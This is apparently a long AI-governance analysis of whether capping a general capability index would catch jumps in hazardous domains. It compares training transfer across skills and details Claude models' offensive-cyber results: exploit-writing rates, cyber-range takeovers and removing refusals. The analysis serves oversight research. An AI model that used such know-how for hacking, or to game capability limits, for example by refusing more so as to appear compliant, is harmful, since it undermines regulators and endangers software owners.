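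Claudiness is some evidence that residuals carry over from one model to the next. The five models that scored highest on it were released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and May 2025 (Claude Opus 4). Each was good at the same kinds of task relative to its general level, so much of the unevenness was already there in the previous model. This strengthens the case for a general cap, at least while a company's priorities stay the same.

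Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the two explanations predict different results if developers' priorities changed. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

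If capabilities rise together only because developers choose to improve them all, a general cap would be less reliable and might make gains more uneven. A developer allowed to raise its index by only two points has a reason to focus on the most profitable skills, where previously it would have improved everything. Correlations from years without a cap may therefore overstate how closely skills would move together under one.

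### Domains that improve at different speeds

Time horizons let researchers compare domains without combining them into one score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from existing benchmark results. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and software were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter and lagged by about two years, but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months, compared with every three months for a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. At those rates, the mathematics horizon would grow sixteenfold in a year and the driving horizon by about half.

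A steady lag like the one in computer use isn't much of a problem for a general cap, because a regulator can predict the weaker skill from the stronger one. The different rates of improvement in driving and mathematics are a bigger problem, but the comparison gives little evidence about how skills move within a language model, because driving systems are separate and built for one purpose. METR also warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy. For some benchmarks it had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It left tests of dangerous capabilities for future work.

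Trends over several years also smooth out whatever happened in any one release. A lagging domain could catch up suddenly if a single weakness causes most of its failures. METR's post cites a finding from OSWorld, a test of computer use, that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. If a model succeeds on 20% of such tasks and bad clicks cause three quarters of its failures, fixing the clicks alone could raise its score to as much as 80%, provided nothing else then went wrong. The same fix might hardly change its performance in mathematics.

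Equal growth in time horizon doesn't necessarily mean equal growth in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If other domains have similar flat stretches, AI systems' time horizons could rise faster in one domain than in another even if their ability grew no faster there.

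### Mathematics and research judgement

The clearest gap in 2026 was between mathematical ability and judgement about research. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the revised hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When that tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

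Models' judgement shows no comparable gain. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reports that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

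The test is too small to show that judgement got worse. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so August's best result was at the edge of that range. The two rounds do show that the newer models brought no large improvement. A general gain as large as the one in mathematics should have been visible even on 92 pairs, unless the experts' labels are too inconsistent for any model to match them much more often than people do.

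In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement in another way. They asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The count of zero useful designs shows that the models were not good enough, but not whether they were improving, because a nearly useful design counts the same as a hopeless one.

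METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it compared two successive Anthropic models. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose answers a computer can check. It based this judgement mainly on a task that involved training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

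Indexes may hide this separation because most of their tests have answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. A general factor drawn from mathematics, coding and multiple-choice science may partly reflect similarities in the tests themselves. If so, a factor that explains much of the variance in scores shows that checkable skills rise together, but not whether other skills rise with them.

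*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work and agents do worse on messy ones. But the slower growth suggests that an index can rise faster than a model's usefulness in actual research.

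Supporters of general limits can accept all of this. Poor judgement about research isn't a hazardous capability, and a skill that lags behind the index is less worrying than one that runs ahead of it. The contrast matters because hazardous domains may differ in the same way. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, so hacking may improve the way mathematics did. It takes weeks in a laboratory to establish whether someone has grown a pathogen successfully, so that skill may be slower to improve or just harder to observe.

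### What would settle the question

Settling this question would require scores for many pairs of successive models from the same developer, on the same tests and with the same tools. For each pair, a researcher would predict the domain step from the general gain and subtract that prediction from the actual step. If the differences had a spread of only one or two index points in cyber and biology, with no large exceptions, the results would favour a general cap. A spread as large as the general step itself would favour separate limits for each domain.

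The researcher would also have to remove the noise in the tests. On a test of 100 questions, if a model has an even chance of solving each one, its score in a single run has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7. If the observed differences had a standard deviation of 8 points, the real differences would have a standard deviation of only about 3.7. Running each test several times would reduce this problem.

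Estimating how often rare jumps occur would take more data than estimating the typical spread. If 20 successive releases contained no large jump, the chance of one in any given release could still be as high as 14%. To get more data, companies could pool their results or include the copies of models they save during training. Anthropic may be able to start on its own, using the scores behind its internal index.

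## Does training aimed at one skill raise others?

The argument for setting a separate limit for each domain depends on a developer being able to improve one skill a lot while the others stay roughly the same. Comparing finished models is a poor test of this, because developers change many things between releases. Cases where pretraining stayed the same are more useful, and experiments that change only the later training and then measure several kinds of skill are better still.

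### Three Claude models with the same pretraining loss

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an upgraded version (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet) in October, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Kaplan's figures, given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), all three models had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

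The first step, a gain of 2.9 points in four months, was unremarkable. The best models without long reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's public index, or 2 points in four months. Most of the 2.9-point gain presumably came from post-training, since loss did not change and both versions have the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* compares the two versions on many benchmarks. The last column below gives the change in log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. Under the index formula, this change equals the benchmark's slope times the gain in capability, so it compares tests with different starting scores more fairly than percentage points do.

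| Test | June 2024 | October 2024 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal coding tasks | 64% | 78% | 0.69 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 33.4% | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.6% | 16.0% | 0.58 |
| TAU-bench, airline customer service | 36.0% | 46.0% | 0.42 |
| MATH | 71.1% | 78.3% | 0.38 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 59.4% | 65.0% | 0.24 |
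| MMLU Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 75.1% | 78.0% | 0.16 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 68.3% | 70.4% | 0.10 |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 95.2% | 94.2% | −0.20 |

Coding improved most. New tools do not explain the gain on SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic used the same scaffold for the models it compared. But scores on most other tests rose too, and competition mathematics rose almost as much as coding after accounting for the low starting score.

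A steep curve alone, without any special training, is unlikely to explain the coding gain. For a general gain of 2.9 points to raise the log-odds by 0.65, SWE-bench Verified would need a slope of about 0.22 per point, close to the slope Epoch AI estimates for ARC-AGI. With that slope, a further general gain of 7.6 points for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, should have raised the score from 49% to about 84%, but Anthropic reported 62.3% at launch.

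Fitting one slope to both steps gives about 0.11 per point. At that rate, the coding gain was equivalent to nearly 6 index points in the first step, when the index rose by 3, and to less than 5 in the second, when the index rose by almost 8. The October upgrade was therefore a small average step with a coding step about twice as large, which is far below the twentyfold gap that a weighted average permits.

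Hacking is the more important comparison, because coding is not itself a hazardous domain. The American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested both versions with the same agents. The British institute gave each version ten attempts at every task. On 29 tasks suited to a technical person without security training, the share solved rose from 82% to 90%, or about two more tasks. On 14 tasks at the level of a security apprentice, it rose from 29% to 36%, or one more task.

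The score rose more, from 59% to 82%, on 17 of the easier tasks, which involved exploiting a weakness. The standard error of that gain is about 15 points if the two results are independent, and the gain was the largest of several compared, so chance could account for much of it. The American institute found no lead on Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, where the upgraded model solved 32.5% and the best of the other models tested solved 35%.

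Anthropic's testers saw stronger results in every hazardous domain they examined, and thought better training and elicitation had produced them. They judged the model did not need stronger safeguards, and the upgrade was too small to trigger the company's full evaluation protocol.

The upgrade also let the October model operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes, an ability that scores for older skills do not reflect. The model completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks when allowed 15 actions per task and 22% when allowed 50, while people complete about 72%. Anthropic concluded that this ability did not change the risks from weapons, hacking or autonomy. But the model gained it during a three-point step, and a cap on the index would not have addressed it.

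The series cannot show whether training in one skill improved the others, because Anthropic may have worked on all of them at once. To find out, someone has to train one skill without training the others.

### Mathematical training in an open model

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems using different methods. Qwen3-14B-Base is an open model with 14 billion parameters that had only been pretrained.

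The researchers trained one copy of the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning, in which the copy learned to reproduce a larger model's written reasoning, using only solutions with correct answers. Both copies were then tested on mathematics and on eight other benchmarks. The averages below come from the individual scores.

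| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Science, coding and medicine (three tests) | 36.6% | 46.2% | 37.5% |
| Conversation, instructions and facts (four tests) | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |
| All twelve tests | 34.5% | 52.7% | 38.7% |

Both methods made the model considerably better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved the other groups of skills, although the training didn't target them. Supervised fine-tuning damaged several skills. The model's score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%, and its coding score from 30% to 22%.

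The supervised copy is an example of a small average step that contains a large jump in one domain. Its mathematics score rose by 22 points, while its average over all twelve tests rose by 4. If mathematics were the hazardous domain, a 5-point cap on the rise in the average would still have allowed this model.

Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 reasoning models released by others. Most models that did well in mathematics did not transfer that gain to other fields, but models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred it better than those trained on worked examples. These models also differed in size, starting point and data, so the experiment on a single model is stronger evidence about the training method.

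The amount of transfer under reinforcement learning depends heavily on one test. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transfer = (average of Δ_b / base_b over the other tests) / (average of Δ_b / base_b over the mathematics tests)

Here base_b is the score on benchmark b before training and Δ_b is the change. The reported relative gain across other reasoning tests is about 80%. But low starting scores can make relative gains very large. The planning test started at 10.7%, so its rise counts as a gain of more than 500%. Without that test, the overall figure falls to about 15%.

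A third copy, trained on worked answers without the long reasoning, gained less than 5 points in mathematics, but its planning score still rose to 69.3%. That rise probably didn't come from better mathematical skill, which is a good reason to set the planning test aside. The base model may have already known much of the material and learned from any of the three methods how to give an answer in the expected form.

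That problem could affect other tests too, because a model fresh from pretraining has had little practice at answering questions. A frontier developer usually starts from a model that has already learned to do this, so the same mathematical training might produce less improvement elsewhere.

### What partial transfer does to a general cap

A simple calculation shows how much transfer a general cap needs. Suppose training raises the targeted domain by Δ_h and every other domain by tΔ_h, where t is the transfer ratio. If the targeted domain has a weight of w in the index, then

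ΔI = Δ_h(w + (1 − w)t), so Δ_h/ΔI = 1/(w + (1 − w)t)

If training raises only one skill, and that skill makes up one twentieth of the average, the skill rises 20 times as much as the average. In Huan's experiment, reinforcement learning raised mathematics by 26 percentage points and the other seven tests, excluding the planning test, by about 8. At that transfer ratio of about 0.32, the trained skill would rise only 2.8 times as much as the average.

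Even modest transfer makes a general index much more sensitive to targeted training, because small gains in the 19 other domains add up. A cap on the index could still allow one domain to improve by nearly three times the average, which might be too much near a dangerous threshold, but it would catch the largest jumps.

But transfer raises an index only if it improves scores on the tests in that index. In Huan's experiment, the science score rose by 15 points and the coding score by 11, but the medical score rose by only 2.6 and instruction following by less than 1. Training in hacking might likewise improve programming a lot and literary translation hardly at all. An index with many programming tests would then rise more than one made up mostly of general knowledge tests.

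After supervised fine-tuning, the model's other scores fell by an average of 14 points, again leaving out the planning test, so the transfer ratio was negative. An index with little weight on mathematics would have fallen too. Frontier developers would not normally release a model with losses this large, but someone who wanted an open model only for hacking might not care about them.

### Why the two methods differ

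To look for an explanation, Huan and colleagues compared each layer's outputs, and the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens, before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed both less than supervised fine-tuning did. On mathematics problems, it most changed the ranking of connecting words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also changed the ranking of many words that had little to do with the task.

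This makes sense given how the methods work. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own text, which mostly makes some of its existing ways of working more common. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate another model, including stylistic habits that do not help with the problem.

The internal measurements do not explain every result, and a small overall shift evidently does not guarantee that a model keeps its other skills. On conversation and instruction tests, the average shift in internal numbers was nearly the same for the reinforcement learning copy (36.9) and the copy that learned from worked reasoning (38.2), yet one copy scored 53% on these tests and the other 21%.

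### The argument that reinforcement learning is narrow

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect less transfer as developers do more reinforcement learning. When a grader reports only success or failure, each attempt provides at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

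−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when it is 90% and 0.08 when it is 1%. A model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets this one result, or more than a million on a long task. In pretraining, every token is a separate lesson worth perhaps 3 bits even late in the process. Pretraining therefore offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on 10,000-token attempts, and the ratio grows with the length of the task.

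The essay suggests that this shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns. Pretraining covered fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics as well as the subjects the developer cared about, so a model that improved on one benchmark had usually improved on untested subjects too. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve one skill without improving the others as much. Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If frontier models are becoming similarly specialized, domain residuals should grow.

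The essay offers this as a hypothesis, which has two problems. Developers trained the Atari systems from scratch, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with knowledge of many subjects that a new habit can draw on. A broadly useful lesson can also take few bits. For example, "check the answer before submitting it" helps in mathematics, programming and hacking. The connecting words in Huan's experiment look more like a habit of this kind than like new mathematical knowledge.

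Still, the experiment was small. A frontier model might learn the general habits first and then spend most of its remaining training on details that help with only one kind of task. Transfer could therefore start high and fall as training continues. Huan and colleagues report scores only from before and after training, so we can't tell from them whether this decline occurred.

### Training on hacking and biology

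Some researchers have trained models directly in hazardous domains. Zhuo and colleagues (2025) built CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 capture-the-flag exercises, and fine-tuned open models on 486 successful attempts. Scores rose by up to 11.6 percentage points on three separate hacking tests with exercises outside the training set, a noticeable gain from very little data. But we can't assume that the models' general ability rose too, because they learned by copying successful attempts, and that kind of training damaged other skills in Huan's experiment.

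In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst a well-equipped misuser could do with it. The fine-tuned versions still did worse in both fields than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold in each.

This result gives some support to the case for general limits. A company with expert staff and plenty of computing power trained a weaker model on two dangerous skills and could not get it to outperform a stronger general model. The starting model seems to have limited what the training could do.

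However, the comparison with o3 shows the level gpt-oss reached, not how much it improved, which is what a step limit restricts. A model that starts far enough behind o3 can gain a lot in hacking and still finish below it. The result also may not hold for a stronger starting model, which would succeed at more of the difficult exercises and so get more useful feedback from them. If that model started just below the High threshold, even a modest gain would take it past the threshold.

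### Holding one skill down

If training can raise one skill, it might also hold one back. Anthropic tried to reduce cyber ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in 2026 after the more capable Mythos Preview. This attempt did not pull Opus 4.7's general score on the AECI below the trend of earlier Claude models. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the trend, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it.

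A general score can't show whether the attempt to reduce hacking ability worked, because hacking has so little weight in it. A regulator would need cyber tests to detect a reduction, just as it would to detect a jump.

Leaving a skill out of training does not necessarily suppress it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters. Its agentic post-training covers software engineering, command-line use, mathematics and science, competitive programming, web search, professional work and general tool use. The report has no separate heading for hacking, but hacking relies on several of these skills. If they transfer, a developer may improve a model's hacking ability without ever giving it a hacking exercise.

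Reflection AI trained Beam on more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks, a very large campaign for an open developer. It found that performance across its evaluations kept improving as it added computing power, with no sign of levelling off. But it trained many skills together, so the improvement shows little about how much any one skill helped the others.

Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these rates don't measure its ability. A model that refuses to explain an attack may still have the knowledge needed to carry it out, and people with the weights can train the refusals away. A domain limit should therefore measure ability with refusals removed. Otherwise, a developer could appear to meet the limit by making the model refuse more often.

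Actually removing a model's hacking ability would be safer, but doing so may also weaken its programming, because the two share skills. Training that made a model worse at finding weaknesses in other people's software could also make it worse at finding faults in its owner's. If developers could separate the two abilities, they could let general capability rise while keeping hacking ability low, and the risk of cyberattacks would be a weaker reason to cap general capability.

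### An experiment that would settle it

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan say outsiders know little about transfer because companies do not publish what their training contained, and without that information outsiders cannot test whether a skill has carried over. Narayanan thinks the handling of unusual cases often has to be learned by doing the work in real organisations. He says significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would be strong evidence against his view.

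A developer could run a much cleaner test than anyone outside. It would make several copies of one finished frontier model and give one copy further reinforcement learning on hacking, one on ordinary programming, one on biology and one on a broad mixture, using the same amount of compute for each. A control copy would get no further training. The developer would then test every copy in each domain with the same tools, on tasks kept out of training, and repeat the tests on versions saved during training.

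The most useful result would be a table of transfer ratios, with a row for each kind of training and a column for each domain. If a domain makes up a twentieth of the index, a ratio of 0.5 would limit its step to about twice the average step, while a ratio of 0.1 would allow a step about seven times the average. If the ratios fell as training continued, correlations from earlier models would poorly predict the effects of heavier post-training.

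The tests would need many tasks. If hacking training raised the hacking score by 20 points and the transfer ratio to biology was 0.3, the biology score would rise by 6 points. With 400 biology tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two copies would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the rise could easily be noise. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. The developer would also need to repeat the training, since two runs with the same exercises can produce models with different scores.

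The developer could use another set of copies to test suppression. It would reduce hacking ability in one copy, check how programming ability changed, and then measure how much further training it took to restore the hacking ability. It should run all of these experiments on a smaller model as well. If transfer changed greatly with model size, results from 14-billion-parameter models would be weak evidence about the models that a step limit is meant to cover.

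## Offensive cyber: the domain jump compared with the average step

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from a release that many people tested closely. In April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in that software first. Hacking ability clearly rose a lot, but it is harder to tell whether it rose more than the general improvement would predict, because Mythos Preview was also much better at most other things.

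### How far the average moved

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of extra progress. The line rises by 2.3 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the average step between them was about 8 points if Opus 4.6 was on the line. Claude Opus 4.7, whose hacking ability Anthropic had tried to limit, came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1 point above the line.

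The 5.8 points are uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could give its strengths more or less weight. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 recalculated Mythos Preview's score as 158.9 (95% interval 156.2 to 162.8). If Anthropic's internal benchmarks include hacking tests, the jump in hacking also raised the average slightly.

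Even so, the average step was not small. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. It attributed the gain to specific advances by its human researchers, which it kept confidential.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Breaking into software takes at least two skills. An attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw that could be used against the program) and then write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed).

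Anthropic's tests cover both. In CyberGym, a model gets a short description of a known flaw in a real program and must trigger the flaw. In the OSS-Fuzz test, it starts at thousands of points in open-source programs and is graded on the worst crash it can cause, from a minor fault to complete control. In the Firefox test, it gets crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147, which have since been fixed, and must write a working exploit. The OSS-Fuzz and Firefox figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

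| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% | 0.9 |
| OSS-Fuzz, less serious crashes from about 7,000 starting points | 250 to 275 | 595 | 0.9 |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete control | 0 | 10 | Not calculable from zero |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 | About 6 |

The first two rows look like ordinary progress. For each index point, earlier Claude models gained about 0.11 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. At that rate, an 8-point step should add 0.9, and scores on both tests of finding or triggering flaws rose by that amount.

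If Opus 4.6 made 300 attempts at writing exploits, its success rate was 0.7%, and a rise to 72% is a change of about 6 in log-odds. An 8-point general step could produce that change only on a test with a slope of about 0.75 per point, more than three times as steep as ARC-AGI's.

Two things somewhat weaken the Firefox result, though. Opus 4.6 made its attempts before Anthropic turned the exercise into a formal test. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes also relied on the same two flaws, so its successes across the 250 attempts are mostly repeats of a few achievements. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Altogether, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

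### Attacks from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break through in many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

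The averages suggest a gradual change, even though a first complete takeover sounds like a new ability. If all steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 completed steps implies a failure rate of about 4.7% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 2.4%. Halving the failure rate is a solid gain, but the share of steps completed rose by only 0.8 in log-odds, similar to the rise in scores for finding flaws.

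Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the AI Security Institute's hardest capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute called this "continued improvement" in a field that was already moving fast, and used the word "significant" only for the results on the ranges.

These April results probably understate the model that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early copy, saved during development, from the stronger one that went to partners on 7 April. The institute retested with the newer copy in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this copy finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts per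 copy, an improvement at least as large as the one on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, would appear nearly one time in five even if the two copies were equally good.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Results were still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the size of the measured step depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

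### Cyber time horizons

The time these tasks take humans allows a rough comparison with METR's general time horizons. If The Last Ones is typical of 20-hour attacks, a model that finishes it six times in ten has a 50% hacking horizon of slightly over 20 hours. The institute found that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' exercises. Lyptus Research has studied cyber horizons more systematically, and Epoch AI uses two of its test results.

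Human time may be a worse guide to difficulty in hacking than in programming, because defences matter so much. A third range, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but adds a few basic protections, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model had finished it by July 2026. Estimates of how long attacks take humans are also uncertain. Anthropic describes a corporate network simulation that would take an expert "over 10 hours" and that no other frontier model had completed. If this is The Last Ones, one estimate of its human time could give a horizon twice as long as the other. General horizons have lately doubled every few months, so an error of that size could hide Mythos Preview's entire lead or account for all of it.

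### A separate index for hacking

Epoch AI has since combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one cyber index, using a version of the method behind its general index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

This is the closest available comparison for the five months by which the model exceeded Anthropic's general trend. Hacking was only about two months further ahead of schedule than the average, a gap well within the uncertainty of the cyber figure alone. The comparison is also imperfect because Epoch AI's trend covers several companies' models, while Anthropic's covers only its own.

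A cyber index can hide an uneven gain, just as a general index can. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploitation, but their targets range from browser flaws to whole networks, and one benchmark concerns defence. A model could be much more than seven months ahead at writing browser exploits without being that far ahead on the rest of the index.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and caused no catastrophe on release, as some sceptics pointed out. Epoch AI finds that the matching results were partly a measurement problem. Some comparisons used the early copy, and others used tests on which both models scored close to full marks. On ExploitBench, a harder test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Mythos Preview reached 69% of the stages towards a full exploit and GPT-5.5 reached 34%. On the cyber index, GPT-5.5 was about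 three months ahead of trend (interval 1 to 5 months).

The sceptics have a better case about finding flaws. At 21 large software organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an equally large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that small models could have done the same work.

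The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more informative. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Elsewhere, Mythos Preview saved people time because it could often write an exploit to confirm that a flaw was real. These objections are consistent with the test scores, where finding flaws improved about as much as ordinary coding did, but they don't challenge the evidence for a jump in exploit writing.

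### Training or a steep curve

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them. The lack of explicit training does not rule out indirect training, since training a model to debug software exercises many of the skills that exploits require.

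Later Claude models allow a partial check. The table below uses figures from the Mythos 5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The AECI score for Opus 4.8 is an estimate based on Anthropic's remark that the model was on the old trend line.

| Measure | Mythos Preview, April | Opus 4.8, May | Mythos 5, June | Opus 5, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | 158.9 | about 155 | 161.3 | 162.1 |
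| ExploitBench, stages reached | 69% | 40% | 78% | 70% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 71% | 9% | 88% | 52% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 77% | 62% | 80% | 79% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets under complete control | 12 | 0 | 13 | 4 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate of working exploits in the Firefox test rose from 9% to 52%, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 in 410 attempts. The general gain was about 7 points. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. If that is right, exploit writing can improve sharply without targeted training, because success at it rises steeply with general capability.

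The intermediate grades show that the models improved moderately at gaining partial control of the Firefox program and much more at turning that control into a working exploit. Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 69% of attempts but turned only 13% of those into a working exploit. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87% of attempts and completed the exploit in 60% of those. For Mythos 5, the figures were 90% and 98%. A tester who counted only working exploits would have seen a leap from almost nothing, but counting partial control as well would have given some warning.

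These models also give a rough slope for the Firefox test. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the log-odds of a working exploit rose by about 0.35 per index point. At that rate, the 8-point step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have raised the rate of working exploits from under 1% to about 10%. The actual rate was about 72%, a gap equivalent to roughly 9 more index points. The slope from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 was steeper, at about 0.48, which predicts 23% for the same step and leaves about 4 index points unexplained.

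The domain residual for writing browser exploits was therefore about 4 to 9 points, compared with an average step of 8. The true range is wider, because each index score could be off by 3 or 4 points and Anthropic may have limited the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, as it did with Opus 4.7. The residual for finding flaws was close to zero. The residual for complete control on OSS-Fuzz cannot be estimated, because Opus 4.6 scored zero.

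### Two models with the same average

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 gives the clearest evidence of a cyber residual. Their AECI scores, 162.1 and 161.3, are statistically indistinguishable, and they cause crashes on almost the same share of OSS-Fuzz targets. But Mythos 5 writes working Firefox exploits 88% of the time, compared with 52% for Opus 5. That gap corresponds to about 4 to 6 index points, depending on which of the two slopes applies.

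On CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attack campaigns, Mythos 5 completed 47% of the tasks and Opus 5 completed 34%. The gap was smaller on other tests. The AI Security Institute found an early copy of Opus 5 similar to Mythos 5 on its ranges. The early copy finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, compared with six for Mythos 5. In Doing Life, it got one step further than any other model, though its average was lower.

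Anthropic released Mythos 5 before Opus 5, but nothing about the models required that order. If it had released Opus 5 first and then Mythos 5, the average would have fallen by 0.8 points while browser exploits became far more reliable. A cap on the general index would not have detected that improvement.

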